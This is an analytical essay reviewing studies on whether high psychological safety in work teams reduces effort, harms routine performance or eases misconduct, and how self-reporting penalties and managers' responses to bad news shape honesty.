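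In *Slacking Off in Comfort* (2019), Hong Deng, Kwok Leung and colleagues argue that a psychologically safe team puts less pressure on its members to work hard because it tolerates mistakes. Easy access to help may reduce effort further, because people can leave the difficult part to a colleague they know will step in. They also cite a 2004 study by Claus Langfred, who found low performance in self-managing teams whose members trusted each other and so monitored each other less.

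People loaf when nobody can tell who did what, whereas psychological safety is about how others react once they can tell. If an editor reads every page from five translators and politely marks the errors, none of them fears humiliation, but each knows that the editor will notice a careless page. The loafing research therefore gives no reason to expect them to slacken. Replacing an editor's ridicule with politeness would reduce effort if the editor also stopped reading closely, or if ridicule was what had kept the translators working.

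### A survey of 80 work groups

Deng and colleagues surveyed 347 employees in 80 Chinese work groups, in fields from finance to health care. Alumni of a Beijing university recruited 67 of the groups from their own workplaces, and the other 13 came from a publishing company. Employees rated their group's psychological safety on Edmondson's seven statements, as well as their own fear of failure and work motivation. Their supervisors rated how readily group members spoke up with suggestions (voice) and the group's learning behavior, such as looking for better ways to work.

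The researchers then split the relation between safety and voice into two paths, one through fear of failure and one through motivation. Groups that scored one point higher on the seven-point safety scale scored .33 lower on fear of failure, and each point less fear went with .54 points more voice, which multiplies out to .18 points more voice. Those groups also scored .42 lower on motivation, and each point less motivation went with .34 points less voice, which takes away .14 points. The researchers split the relation between safety and learning behavior in the same way.

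| | Through less fear of failure | Through less motivation | Both paths together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | +.18 | −.14 | +.04 |
| Learning behavior | +.16 | −.22 | −.05 |

The last figure was calculated from unrounded numbers. None of the 95 percent confidence intervals for the four separate paths included zero. Yet the simple correlation between safety and voice was only .03, and the correlation between safety and learning behavior was .10. Neither differed reliably from zero. Deng and colleagues think safety can have opposing effects that cancel each other out, which would explain why some earlier studies found no effect of safety on learning.

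Their case is weaker than it looks from the numbers, mostly because of how they measured motivation. They used a scale of time commitment, with statements about working more hours than most coworkers and always being the first to arrive and the last to go home. Long hours can be a sign of fear as much as of effort, since someone who is afraid of the boss may stay until the boss leaves. Groups with more fear of failure did report longer hours (r = .28). The safer groups may have scored lower on motivation partly because they spent less time looking busy.

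To respond to the statements, people also have to compare themselves with their coworkers. Only one person in an office can be the first to arrive, so it isn't clear what a high or low group average means.

A single survey also can't show whether the long hours or the low safety came first. A group with an impossible deadline will work late, and its members may become impatient with each other, which would make the group feel less safe. Long hours would then accompany low safety even if safety had no effect on effort. Because the supervisors rated voice and learning rather than finished work, we can't tell from the survey whether the safer groups got less done.

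### An experiment with 96 student groups

Deng and colleagues ran an experiment to separate cause from effect. They put 288 undergraduates at two Chinese universities into groups of three and asked each group to imagine that it worked for a consulting firm and to think of ways to improve teaching at their university.

Half the groups read that their firm had a safe climate, in which members appreciated each other's efforts, made no negative comments about mistakes and could easily get help. The other half read that members monitored each other's efforts, criticized people who made mistakes and could hardly ask for help. After a practice task, the high-safety groups discussed what had gone well and badly. The low-safety groups had to pick their worst performer, criticize that person and send them out of the group for a while.

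The researchers also varied the firm's culture. Some groups read that the firm valued cooperation and group work (a collectivist culture), and others read that it valued individual effort and competition (an individualist culture). Afterwards, the students rated their fear of failure and their motivation on seven-point scales. This time, the motivation statements were about effort on the task itself, such as "I was working hard on this task."

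| | Low safety | High safety |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of failure, collectivist groups | 3.90 | 2.91 |
| Fear of failure, individualist groups | 3.54 | 3.43 |
| Motivation, collectivist groups | 5.08 | 5.15 |
| Motivation, individualist groups | 5.20 | 4.90 |

In collectivist groups, psychological safety reduced fear by one point and did not significantly change motivation. In individualist groups, it barely changed fear but lowered motivation by .3 of a point. Deng and colleagues explain that members of collectivist groups care more about what the others think of them, so they have more fear for safety to reduce, and they feel obliged to contribute even when nobody will criticize them.

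The loss of effort was small. The researchers estimate that safety, by lowering motivation, reduced individualist groups' output by about a third of an idea per person and their working time by 40 seconds. The average across all groups was 4.7 ideas per person and eight and a half minutes of work. When the researchers pooled the data from the two cultures, safety had no significant effect on motivation, so the experiment did not reproduce the survey's main negative finding.

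It's also hard to say why the individualist groups worked harder in the low-safety condition. Psych Safety points out that this condition combined interpersonal risk with mutual monitoring and public criticism. Students may have tried harder because others were watching their effort, a form of accountability, or because they feared being the one sent out. Deng and colleagues can't separate accountability from fear because they didn't measure accountability, and they say future research should.

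Groups whose students rated themselves as feeling safer reported *more* motivation (a correlation of .23) and spent longer on the task (.24). The students gave these ratings after the task, so a session that went well may have left them feeling both safe and hard-working. But if feeling safe were enough to make people slacken, we would expect negative correlations. The low-safety condition may have raised effort through monitoring and competition, which a manager could keep without the ridicule.

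The experiment had no group whose members checked each other's work and also treated mistakes kindly. A better design would separately vary whether anyone checks each person's work and whether teammates respond to mistakes with ridicule or help. If effort dropped only when the checking stopped, managers could make teams safer without reducing effort. If it dropped when the ridicule stopped, even though the checking continued, greater safety would itself reduce effort.

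Deng and colleagues advise managers to maintain accountability while making groups safer, for instance by stressing that the group can't succeed without each member's contribution. They don't recommend less safety, and Edmondson would be unlikely to object to their advice.

### Distraction in routine work

Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli make the broader claim in *The limits of psychological safety* (2023) that performance of routine tasks rises with psychological safety up to a moderate level and then falls. They base this on five studies.

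| Sample | Measure of performance |
|---|---|
| 474 employees of 11 knowledge-based companies | Supervisors' ratings |
| 301 nurses in one hospital | Appraisal ratings |
| 365 employees in a biomedical start-up setting | Supervisors' ratings |
| 82 units of a high-tech company | Supervisors' ratings of each unit's proficiency |
| 229 stores of a retail chain over four years | Secret shoppers' scores for service, and revenue per hour |

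Their main explanation is distraction, since an employee who devotes time and attention to new ideas has less of both for daily work. A very safe climate may also encourage people to experiment with tasks they should do the same way every time. According to a summary that quotes *The limits of psychological safety* at length, the researchers looked at American data on 923 occupations and found innovation among the top five requirements of only 20. They conclude that most tasks in most jobs are probably routine.

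That doesn't quite follow. Innovation can rank sixth among the requirements of a nurse's job even if much of the job consists of judging unclear situations. People also need to speak up in work that requires no new ideas, such as when a cashier notices the till charging the wrong price.

People can also be distracted without reducing their effort. A nurse who spends the morning redesigning the drug trolley may be working as hard as ever while the drug round falls behind. Cappelli's second explanation, which is closer to Deng and colleagues', is that people may take a "no bad ideas" culture to mean that poor performance has no consequences. He told Fortune (2023) that the case for psychological safety was "a lot narrower" than most people would expect.

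The researchers also propose that collective accountability, group members' shared experience of having to answer for their decisions and actions, limits the harm. They think it draws attention back to the routine tasks, much as a supervisor does. If they are right, high safety should do harm mainly where collective accountability is low.

### What an inverted U requires

An inverted U is a curve that rises to a peak and then falls. To show that psychological safety and performance follow this pattern, researchers need data from enough people or teams beyond the peak to be confident that performance falls there. If the curve only flattens, safety has diminishing returns, which means that more of it helps less and less but does no harm.

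Suppose that a team's performance *P* depends on its safety *s*, on a scale from 1 to 7, as follows:

*P* = 20 + 24*s* − 2*s*²

The slope of this curve is how fast performance rises as safety rises, and here it equals 24 − 4*s*.

| Safety | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | 74 | 84 | 90 | 92 | 90 |
| Slope | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 | −4 |

Performance rises with psychological safety, levels off as safety approaches 6, and then dips by two points. A team at 7 still does better than a team at 4. A plot of the slope falls steadily from left to right, even where performance is still improving, so anyone who mistakes it for a plot of performance will think that safety does harm almost everywhere.

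The curve bends downward because the squared term, −2*s*², is negative. If the term were +2*s*², the curve would bend upward, and each step up in safety would add more than the last. A negative sign alone doesn't prove an inverted U, because the peak may lie outside the range of the teams' scores. If the term were −*s*², for example, the peak would be at 12, far off the end of the scale. Uri Simonsohn therefore proposed a stricter test in 2018, which fits one straight line to the low values and another to the high values and requires the first to rise and the second to fall.

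### Geraghty's critique

In *Nonlinear PS & Performance*, Tom Geraghty argues that Eldor and her colleagues confuse psychological safety with low standards and conflict avoidance, and that their evidence doesn't support their conclusions. He first published his critique in September 2023, two months after their paper came out.

He has a commercial interest in the question. When Voltage Control interviewed him for a podcast, it introduced him as the founder of a psychological safety business, and the Psych Safety website offers courses and tool kits on the subject. Such a business could lose customers if managers decide that their teams are already safe enough. But the statistical objections don't depend on his motives, and they are specific enough for the original researchers to rebut if they are wrong.

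Psych Safety says in its review of *The limits of psychological safety* that the paper's main plots show the slope of performance against safety rather than performance itself. In the three studies that give a percentile, the slope is positive from average safety until it turns negative at the 97th percentile or higher. In a sample of 301 nurses, about nine would be above the 97th percentile. A downturn among so few could easily be chance, and Psych Safety says the paper reports no confidence interval or test for it.

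The critics haven't been entirely consistent about this. Another version of Psych Safety's page on *The limits of psychological safety* puts the turning points between the 80th and 97th percentiles. A downturn starting at the 80th percentile would involve about 60 of the 301 nurses and be much harder to dismiss.

The method behind the plots could also produce a false downturn. Kernel regularized least squares fits a flexible curve and estimates its slope at each point in the data. The method's developers warn that its estimates drift toward the sample average where there is little data. If the few employees who feel safest perform better than average, this drift will make the curve slope downward whether or not their performance falls.

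The squared terms are harder for the authors to explain. They ran regressions with squared terms to support the plots, and according to the review these terms were positive for six of the seven outcomes (the nurses and the stores had two each). A positive term means the curve bends upward, which can't be evidence for an inverted U and also counts against diminishing returns across most of the range. A late downturn is still possible, because a regression with a single bend could miss a fall that affects only the top few percent.

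The evidence for the buffer is thin too. The researchers tested it on four outcomes in three of the studies, and by the review's count, the slope they predicted was statistically significant for only one. For the high-tech company's units, the slope was positive, although the paper's text describes a decrease. The review also reports that the third study's table of basic statistics repeats the second's. It adds that the online project where the paper says its data are stored contained no data files, so outsiders couldn't use it to rerun the analysis.

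Even Psych Safety considers the retail study the strongest of the five, because it used secret shoppers and sales records, which aren't subject to a supervisor's biases. In stores with low collective accountability, more safety went with worse service and lower revenue per hour. This is what one would expect if comfort without accountability did harm, and it is the paper's most relevant result on whether safety needs accountability. But it comes from one retail chain, and at least one of the two retail results was not significant, since only one of the four tests was. It also shows a decline rather than a rise followed by a fall. A simpler explanation may be that staff in stores with few customers feel quite safe and take little money per hour, whatever their manager does.

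Eldor and Hodor (2024), two of the original authors, repeated the claim a year after the critique without mentioning the critique. Their article, *האם מתן ביטחון פסיכולוגי לעובדים תמיד מועיל לביצועי עובדים?* ("Does giving employees psychological safety always help their performance?"), describes the hospital, the drug company and the retail chain. They write that performance falls dramatically once psychological safety passes a turning point, which they place at 5.3 and 5.5 out of 7 for the two measures of nurses' work, 3.4 out of 5 for the drug company, and 3.6 and 4.1 out of 5 for service and sales in the stores.

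Those turning points look too low to be the 97th percentile. The average group in Deng and colleagues' survey scored 5.04 on a similar seven-point scale, so 5.3 would be only slightly above average there. Perhaps the nurses in this hospital felt unusually unsafe. Or the reported points may mark where the slope begins to fall rather than where it drops below zero, in which case the true turning points would be much higher. Publishing the data, or a plot of performance itself with its margin of error, would settle this.

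Psych Safety concludes that the published evidence neither establishes nor rules out a decline at high levels of safety. That seems right, although the retail result gives some reason to look further at workplaces with little accountability. So does Higgins and colleagues' finding that the New York schools they studied did best with relatively low safety and high felt accountability.

Theorists have tried to explain the harm before anyone has measured it well. *The double-edged sword effect of psychological safety climate* (2021) offers a conceptual framework for the benefits and harms of safety, and Cangiano's *How safe is too safe?* (2026) proposes another with two pathways. Better measurement would probably help more now than more theory. Deng and colleagues did not measure accountability, and Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli did not measure effort or distraction.

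### Should managers aim for less safety?

Cappelli and Eldor turned the findings into advice for managers in a January 2024 Harvard Business Review article. According to Becker's Hospital Review, they wrote that psychological safety is "a question of degree" and criticized earlier research for looking only at average effects. They said a manager who worries about too much safety could strengthen collective accountability or, as "a simpler option," hold back on safety.

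Holding back on safety may be simpler, but the data don't support it. By the researchers' own account, safety improves routine performance up to the turning point. If that point is near the 97th percentile, about 97 out of 100 employees would gain from more safety and three might lose. A manager also has no easy way to know where a team stands, because a score of 5.3 means little without other teams to compare it with. Holding back would make sense only if a manager already knew that the team was exceptionally safe and that its members weren't held accountable, and in that case the more obvious remedy is to start checking their work.

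Cappelli took a more moderate position when he told Knowledge at Wharton that companies should stop pushing managers to maximize safety, because "good enough is good enough." Sanner and Bunderson's meta-analysis provides a decent argument for this in routine jobs. It found a weaker link between safety and performance in simpler work, so a supermarket chain might reasonably spend its training budget on something else. The correlations were still positive, so the chain would have no reason to make its staff feel less safe.

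Some of the disagreement is about what "psychological safety" means. Cappelli asked whether anyone could imagine getting a bad but deserved appraisal and "feeling psychologically safe after it." By Edmondson's definition they could, because an employee may be disappointed with a poor rating and still feel free to ask what went wrong. But people answering a survey don't have her definition in front of them, and some may use the term as Cappelli does. In a workplace where nobody ever gets a bad review, those people would report high safety, and their performance might suffer because nobody was checking it. A researcher could then easily blame the poor work on psychological safety instead of the lack of checking.

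Psych Safety's *Too Much PS?*, a reply to the Harvard Business Review article, argues that the idea of too much safety misrepresents the concept and spreads harmful misconceptions. In the HBR article, however, Eldor and Hodor write that nothing justifies making an employee feel threatened or afraid to speak, and that low safety harms performance in every kind of work. They also want managers to be able to criticize poor work respectfully without worrying about causing discomfort, which is compatible with high safety in Edmondson's sense.

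Eldor and Hodor's advice about mistakes is harder to defend. They suggest that managers tailor safety to the task, so that employees feel free to ask for help and offer ideas but less free to take risks. In work that requires strict adherence to procedure, they say, employees should ideally answer "not true" to the statement that mistakes are not held against them. Their example is a nurse, who shouldn't be creative with drug doses. That is true, but a nurse can follow the protocol exactly and still misread a label. If nurses believe that any mistake will count against them, they have a reason not to report it, and the doctor may not find out in time to treat the patient.

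## Does high psychological safety make misconduct easier?

Suggesting cheating to teammates is an interpersonal risk, much like admitting a mistake. Colleagues may think less of the person or report them to the boss. If a team never punishes anyone for speaking up, its members may find it easier to suggest cheating as well as to admit mistakes. This problem is separate from reduced effort, because people can work hard while committing fraud.

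Suppose three students are grading their own project against a checklist, and one notices a criterion they never covered and wonders about ticking it anyway. If she thinks the other two would be disgusted, she will probably say nothing, even if they are wondering the same thing. If she feels safe, she may suggest it, but another student who feels safe can say no. Because safety makes both the suggestion and the objection easier, this mechanism implies that safer teams act more on what their members privately find acceptable, not that they always cheat more.

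### An impossible criterion in student coursework

Pearsall and Ellis (2011), in *Thick as Thieves*, studied 126 student teams to see whether high psychological safety makes misconduct easier. The 378 management undergraduates, about a third of them women, were in study groups of three that had already worked together for months (Fradera, 2011, *Psychologically safe teams can incubate bad behaviour*).

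The students rated themselves on items about different ethical outlooks. Someone with a utilitarian outlook judges an action by its results, so they may bend a rule for a good enough end. Someone with a formalist outlook judges an action by whether it follows the rules. The researchers averaged the three members' utilitarian ratings to get a team score. They measured psychological safety with statements like Edmondson's.

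Each team then graded a piece of its own coursework. The scoring criteria included an issue that the assignment could not have covered, so any team that gave itself credit for it was making a false claim. This can detect cheating without asking anyone to confess, but it would also catch a team that gave itself credit for every item without reading the criteria.

More utilitarian teams made more unethical decisions and behaved less ethically, while teams with a formalist outlook made fewer unethical decisions. According to Fradera, whether highly utilitarian teams cheated depended almost entirely on whether they felt psychologically safe. Those that didn't feel safe behaved almost as well as other teams.

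Quartz's *Psychology can explain why wildly successful teams get tempted* says that only psychologically safe teams were willing to suggest cheating and carry it out. It doesn't mention the utilitarian outlook, and "only" is too strong, since highly utilitarian teams that felt unsafe behaved almost, but not quite, as well as the rest. The misreading is understandable, because Pearsall and Ellis end their summary of the results by saying that teams with high safety "were more likely to engage in unethical behaviors". But that clause explains how safety altered the effect of a utilitarian outlook, and is not a separate finding that safety causes cheating.

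Some invented figures show why the difference matters. Suppose these percentages of teams cheated:

| | Low safety | High safety |
|---|---|---|
| Less utilitarian teams | 10 | 10 |
| More utilitarian teams | 12 | 40 |

With equal numbers of teams in each group, 25 percent of the safe teams cheated and 11 percent of the unsafe teams did. Anyone who ignored the teams' outlook would conclude that safety more than doubles cheating, even though it made no difference in half the teams. If safety instead reduced cheating in the less utilitarian teams from 10 percent to 4, because someone felt able to object, 22 percent of safe teams overall would still cheat, twice the rate for unsafe teams.

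Pearsall and Ellis also measured safety rather than assigning it, so they can't show that it made the utilitarian teams cheat. Three students who have cheated together all term may feel safe with each other because of it. The sample is also small for finding an interaction. If the 126 teams were divided evenly, each of the four groups in the table would have about 31, and a few teams ticking one box differently could change the result a good deal. Fradera adds the researchers' caution that academic cheating has fairly low stakes.

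### A survey of 38,000 employees

At first sight, the largest survey on the subject supports the opposite conclusion. *Fostering Ethical Conduct Through Psychological Safety* (Ferrère, Rider and colleagues, including Edmondson, MIT Sloan Management Review, 2022) describes the survey, in which more than 38,000 employees of the drug company Novartis, in over 100 countries, answered questions about psychological safety and any unethical behavior they had seen in the past year.

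People who felt less safe had seen more misconduct. They were also less likely to report it through a channel where leaders might act on it, such as a line manager, human resources or a hotline. Some told only friends or family, or nobody at all. The link between safety and reporting remained after the researchers adjusted for how fair and trustworthy people thought the company was, which makes it less likely that the link only reflected a generally good workplace.

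The survey still can't show that making people feel safer would reduce misconduct. Edmondson and her co-authors favor the reverse explanation for the first result, that seeing misconduct makes people feel less safe. They think feeling unsafe is unlikely to make people notice misconduct, but it might, since an employee who is afraid of her colleagues could watch them more closely or suspect worse motives. One event could also affect both answers. If a manager bullies his staff, they may count the bullying as unethical behavior and feel unsafe because of it.

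It is also unclear whether psychological safety leads people to report misconduct or reporting it makes them feel safer. An employee who told her manager about a faked invoice, and saw him deal with it properly, may feel safer than she did before.

Survey results also depend on what people count as misconduct. Suppose four sales representatives inflate their expenses together and regard it as part of the job. All four may report in the survey that they feel very safe and have seen nothing unethical. A team like the utilitarian students in Pearsall and Ellis's study would then look like one of the most ethical in the company.

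The two studies are compatible because they are about people in different positions. Pearsall and Ellis studied people deciding together whether to cheat, while the Novartis survey covered people who had seen something they disapproved of. Psychological safety could help the first group to cheat and the second to report what they had seen.

### Loyalty to the group

Perhaps the student teams that felt safe cheated out of loyalty, since they had spent months together, long enough to become attached. Loyal members believe that acting in the group's interests is right, whereas members who feel safe expect the group to react well when they speak up. People can feel either one without the other. A new recruit may feel safe in a friendly office without feeling any loyalty to it, and a soldier may be devoted to a unit whose sergeant terrifies him.

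*Blind loyalty* (Hildreth, Gino and Bazerman, 2016) reports nine studies of loyalty and cheating. In the first, 57 students in groups of three spent ten minutes discussing either loyalty or globalization, and those who discussed loyalty then signed a pledge to their group. Each student then had five minutes alone in a cubicle to search 20 grids of numbers for pairs that added up to 10. Students reported their own scores, and each pair they claimed earned 25 cents for each member of their group. Hidden markings on the papers let the researchers check the claims. Twenty percent of the students who had discussed loyalty cheated, compared with 44 percent of those who had discussed globalization.

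The pledge mentioned "honor and integrity", which might have discouraged cheating by itself. In a later study, the researchers used a plain pledge of loyalty and added a group that discussed loyalty without pledging anything. In the pledge group 24 percent cheated, and in the loyalty discussion group 21 percent did, compared with 50 percent of those who had discussed globalization. Hildreth and his co-authors think that loyalty brings other virtues, including honesty, to mind.

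Competition removed this benefit. The researchers told some participants to take the task seriously, and others that they were up against two rival groups for a big bonus. (In the last study, both messages urged people to win, but only one mentioned rivals.) These are the percentages who cheated:

| | Little competition, more loyal | Little competition, less loyal | Strong competition, more loyal | Strong competition, less loyal |
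|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 fraternity members | 23 | 55 | 66 | 42 |
| 208 people online | 31 | 65 | 51 | 60 |
| 209 people online | 40 | 66 | 60 | 56 |

Hildreth and colleagues write in their abstract that loyal people "cheated more" when competition was high. They cheated more than loyal people facing little competition, but not reliably more than less loyal people facing the same competition. The second difference was marginal among the fraternity members (p = .083) and far from significant in both online studies. Competition made loyal people about as dishonest as everyone else, which is a weaker claim than that loyalty makes people more dishonest.

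So loyalty doesn't easily explain the cheating in Pearsall and Ellis's teams. Hildreth and colleagues also tested 90 marketing students in project groups that had worked together for about two months, and the more loyal members cheated less. They were also more willing to say they would report hazing in a hypothetical scenario. But the students in this study cheated alone in a cubicle, so nobody had to suggest cheating to anyone else. Psychological safety should matter most when someone has to make that suggestion, so these experiments can't rule out its effect. Loyalty can also distort how people respond to someone else's wrongdoing. RealKM's *Brain power* (2025) summarizes later work by Berry and Hildreth in which loyalty to one person influenced people's support for a stranger.

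Another reason for caution about the loyalty results is that Francesca Gino, one of the three authors, went on administrative leave from Harvard in June 2023, when the university, concerned about data tampering, requested the retraction of four other articles she had co-authored. Bazerman, Minson and colleagues note in *About 'Many Co-Authors'* that Gino has denied wrongdoing and sued Harvard. They and other co-authors set up Many Co-Authors to collect information about the data behind all her joint papers, but have not vetted that information. An independent replication of the loyalty findings would be the best reassurance.

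### Shared rewards and silence

Team members may also tolerate cheating because they gain from it, an idea reflected in the title of Wiltermuth's (2011) paper, *Cheating more when the spoils are split*. In *Turning a Blind Eye to Team Members' Unethical Behavior*, Hu, Adam and colleagues (2024) examined whether people report a teammate who has cheated.

In their second study, 121 Americans recruited online joined what they thought was a team of three and searched grids for sets of numbers adding up to 10. They learned there were at most 15 correct answers. A teammate, actually simulated by a computer, then claimed to have found 21. Some participants earned a bonus for their own answers, while others split a bonus for the whole team's answers. Everyone then gave anonymous feedback on their teammates.

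The researchers found the same pattern when they asked Chinese employees to imagine a colleague lying to a customer and when they asked American salespeople about misconduct they had witnessed. A final experiment varied whether the cheater was on the participant's own team. The table gives the percentage who reported the misconduct.

| | Individual reward | Team reward |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese employees, imagined case, anonymous feedback | 86 | 71 |
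| Online task, anonymous feedback | 53 | 18 |
| American salespeople, real case, told someone in authority | 72 | 38 |
| Online task, cheat on own team, anonymous feedback | 46 | 24 |
| Online task, cheat on another team, anonymous feedback | 29 | 32 |

Salespeople whose pay mixed individual and team rewards were in between, at 60 percent. In the experiments, rewards were randomly assigned and feedback was anonymous, so fear of the teammate can't explain much of the gap. Shared rewards can keep people quiet without any change in psychological safety.

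Hu and colleagues attribute the silence to weaker moral anger. A teammate who cheats for a personal bonus gains an unfair advantage over the others, whereas one who cheats for a team bonus shares the proceeds. They found no sign that people stayed silent for their own gain, but few people admit to such a motive in a questionnaire, so this part of the argument is less secure than the main result. Most participants also weren't very angry. On a scale from 1 (no anger) to 5, anger at a cheating teammate in the final experiment averaged 1.39 with individual rewards and 1.09 with team rewards.

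Pearsall and Ellis's students graded their work as a team, so all three members presumably stood to gain from a false tick. This was true of every team, so it can't explain why safe utilitarian teams cheated more than unsafe ones. But that difference may still have depended on the shared gain. If each student had received a separate mark, teammates might have objected more to a suggestion to cheat for one person's benefit.

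### Proposing, objecting and reporting

A crew of four elevator inspectors is running late, and one of them suggests signing off the last two elevators without opening the shaft. Whether he feels safe suggesting this depends on how he expects the other three to react. Even if he does, a second inspector may not feel safe objecting, because a crew can welcome a shortcut and shun anyone who objects to it. A third inspector who wants to report the shortcut to head office has to consider both how her crew will treat her afterward and whether head office will protect her.

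An inspection crew may have any combination of safety to propose a shortcut, safety to object to one, and safety to report one. If it is safe to propose a shortcut but not to object, one dishonest member may be enough to commit everyone to it. If it is equally safe to object, the outcome depends more on what the inspectors think is right. If the crew never agrees on a shortcut but one inspector takes them secretly, safety to report may matter most.

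Quartz treats all of these as one thing. It describes Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage that defrauded its customers, as a tight-knit and secure place where employees could be frank. They may well have felt safe proposing a fraud, but that doesn't tell us what happened to anyone who objected. Quartz also says that Yesenia Guitron went against the climate of psychological safety when she took Wells Fargo to court over fake accounts. She had already tried several times to raise the problem inside the bank. Psychological safety in Edmondson's sense includes being able to raise a problem with the team, so it is odd to count her persistence as a breach of it.

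Edmondson's seven statements are all about life within the team. One is about whether members can bring up problems and tough issues, which comes close to objecting. The risk in "It is safe to take a risk on this team" could be proposing a shortcut or objecting to one, so the inspectors in both positions might agree with it equally strongly. None of the statements covers what happens to someone who reports a teammate to an outsider. A manager therefore can't tell from a high score whether people on the team stop misconduct or plan it.

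The Novartis survey comes closer to measuring how safe it is to report misconduct, because it asked witnesses what they did. Eighty percent of those who reported an incident went to their line manager. That works if the manager is honest, but helps little if the manager proposed the misconduct or earns a bonus from it. In the University of Bath's *New study reveals unintended ethical faultline in team-based reward systems* (2024), Hajo Adam, who co-wrote the team rewards study, recommended that employers mix team and individual rewards and make it safe to blow the whistle. Making everyone more guarded with their teammates might discourage a few dishonest proposals, but it would also discourage objections to the ones still made.

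### A better test

Researchers could measure proposals and objections separately by placing an actor in some teams. As Pearsall and Ellis did, they would ask teams of three to grade their own work against a checklist that included a criterion that was impossible to meet, but they would first randomly assign each team to a safer or less safe climate. The actor would suggest ticking that criterion, so each team with an actor would face the same proposal, and the researchers could count how often somebody objected. In teams without an actor, they could count how often somebody made the suggestion unprompted. Afterward, each student would talk privately to a member of the teaching staff and could report what happened.

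The researchers would also need to measure each student's ethical outlook and loyalty before the task, and randomly give some teams a shared mark and others individual marks. If the mechanism is right, greater safety should produce more dishonest suggestions in utilitarian teams and more objections in formalist ones. If safety increased cheating equally in both, something else would explain it, such as a belief that nobody in a safe team faces consequences. The study would need far more than 126 teams, because dividing 126 by outlook, climate and type of mark would leave about 16 in each group.

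In companies, researchers could measure each team's psychological safety in January and have auditors check a random sample of its expense claims over the following year. Unlike a survey of witnesses, auditors could catch the four sales representatives who see nothing wrong with what they do.

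## How can an organization forgive the report without excusing the work?

Auditors check only a sample of expense claims, so a sales representative who has padded one can often escape notice by saying nothing. Her employer could offer a lighter penalty to anyone who owns up. If that penalty is still too heavy, she will keep quiet, and if there is none at all, she has less reason to be honest on the next claim.

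### The price of a confession

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, modeled how to set penalties when people can report their own violations. In their model, an authority examines each person with probability *p* and imposes a sanction *s* on anyone it finds guilty. Someone who confesses receives a sanction *r* instead and avoids the examination. A guilty person who compares average penalties will therefore confess if *r* is no more than *p* × *s*.

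Suppose a warehouse detects a quarter of its safety violations and fines the worker $100 each time. Keeping quiet then costs a worker 0.25 × $100 = $25 on average. The warehouse can choose what to charge workers who report themselves:

| Charge for reporting | What a worker does after a violation | Average cost of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| $60 | Keeps quiet | $25 |
| $24 | Reports it | $24 |
| $0 | Reports it | $0 |

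At $60, nobody accepts the offer. At $24, workers report their violations, and each violation costs them almost as much as before. A worker who could save $10 worth of effort by leaving the guard off a machine still has good reason to leave it on. At $0, he would leave it off and report himself afterward.

Confessions also save the inspectors work. If 200 of 1,000 workers break a rule, inspectors who examine a quarter of the workforce make 250 examinations and catch about 50 violators. If violators report themselves, the inspectors need to examine only a quarter of the other 800, and the warehouse learns of all 200 violations. It has to keep the $100 fine for people who say nothing, because the risk of that fine makes paying $24 attractive. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, every guilty person confesses, so only innocent people whom an inspector wrongly accuses pay the full fine.

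In practice, not all offenders confess. Kaplow and Shavell suggest that the discount for confessing is often too small, that some people underestimate the risk of staying silent, and that others know they are unlikely to be caught. A worker alone on the night shift, with a 5 percent chance of detection, says nothing because the penalty for reporting is $24 and the expected penalty for silence is $5.

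The model also leaves out what colleagues think. If a worker expects ridicule from them that he would pay $15 to avoid, reporting costs him $39, so he keeps quiet. A manager who stops the ridicule makes reporting worthwhile again without lowering the charge.

Many workplace errors are much harder to detect than a missing guard. If a ward detects one wrong dose in 50 and the fine is $100, a nurse who stays silent pays only $2 per error on average, so the nurse will report an error only if the fine for a reported error is below $2. The hospital may as well charge nothing for reported errors, since it gives up just $2 of deterrence. In general, the harder an error is to detect, the less an organization loses by waiving the penalty for those who report it. A prompt report can also limit the harm, a benefit that Kaplow and Shavell mention for toxic spills but leave out of their calculations.

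### When a manager acts on bad news

Managers usually want bad news early so they can act on it. Levitt and Snyder (1997), in *Is no news bad news?*, show that acting on it can make it harder to reward effort. In their model, an employee chooses how hard to work on a project, and the manager can't see his choice. He then privately learns the project's chance of success and reports it to her.

An employee's early warning that a project may fail doesn't make his effort harder to judge if the manager lets the project continue. For instance, she might license another company's technology as a backup and still pay him according to the project's result. But if she cancels the project, nobody finds out whether it would have worked, and she loses her only evidence of how hard he tried.

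Some invented figures show how expensive this can be. Suppose a project earns the company $50,000 if it succeeds and loses $50,000 if it fails. If the developer coasts, the project's chance of success is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. If he works hard, a burden equivalent to losing $1,000, higher chances become more likely (80 percent is twice as likely as 40 percent), and the average chance rises from one half to two thirds. Levitt and Snyder's formulas give the cheapest bonuses that make hard work worth his while. He gets nothing if the project runs and fails.

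| Manager's policy | Bonus for success | Bonus for a warning that ends the project | Average bonus | Average profit after the bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cancel | $6,000 | none | $4,000 | $12,700 |
| Cancel if the chance is below 25% | $7,100 | $1,800 | $4,800 | $14,000 |
| Cancel if the chance is below 50% | $12,000 | $6,000 | $8,500 | $12,300 |

The developer earns more for warning that a project will fail than for letting it fail unannounced, though less than for a success. Without the payment for warning, he would keep a doomed project going in the hope of a lucky result. But a developer who makes little effort can collect that payment too, and will do so more often because more of his projects are doomed. The manager therefore has to raise the bonus for success to keep hard work worthwhile.

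Every project with less than a 50 percent chance of success loses money on average, yet the manager does worse by canceling them all than by canceling none. In the table, she does best by canceling only the worst ones. Levitt and Snyder conclude that managers should commit in advance to letting some losing projects run. A manager who can't keep such a promise may be better off not asking for warnings. They mention that a manager can make the promise believable by moving a team off site with its own budget or by being too busy to interfere.

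A manager who sends extra staff or changes the plan makes the evidence harder to interpret in the same way. Once the manager of the late billing system agreed to move only the active customers' records, nobody could learn how the original plan would have turned out.

The problem is smaller than in the model when managers have other evidence of effort. Levitt and Snyder call monitoring a substitute for bonuses that reward warnings, and note that it is easy with bank tellers but hard in research. A manager who reads a developer's code every week can cancel the project and still know whether the developer worked. Their examples from real organizations are anecdotes, as they acknowledge, so the model is more useful for explaining the trade-off than for estimating its size.

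### Tolerating early failure

People who try a new method will often fail at first, even when trying it is a good idea. Suppose the usual method works half the time, so an employee who uses it twice can expect one success. A new method has an estimated 45 percent chance of working at first, but one success would raise that estimate to 75 percent. An employee who tries the new method, keeps it if it works and otherwise goes back to the usual one can expect 1.06 successes in two attempts, so the company gains slightly from the trial even though the first attempt will probably fail.

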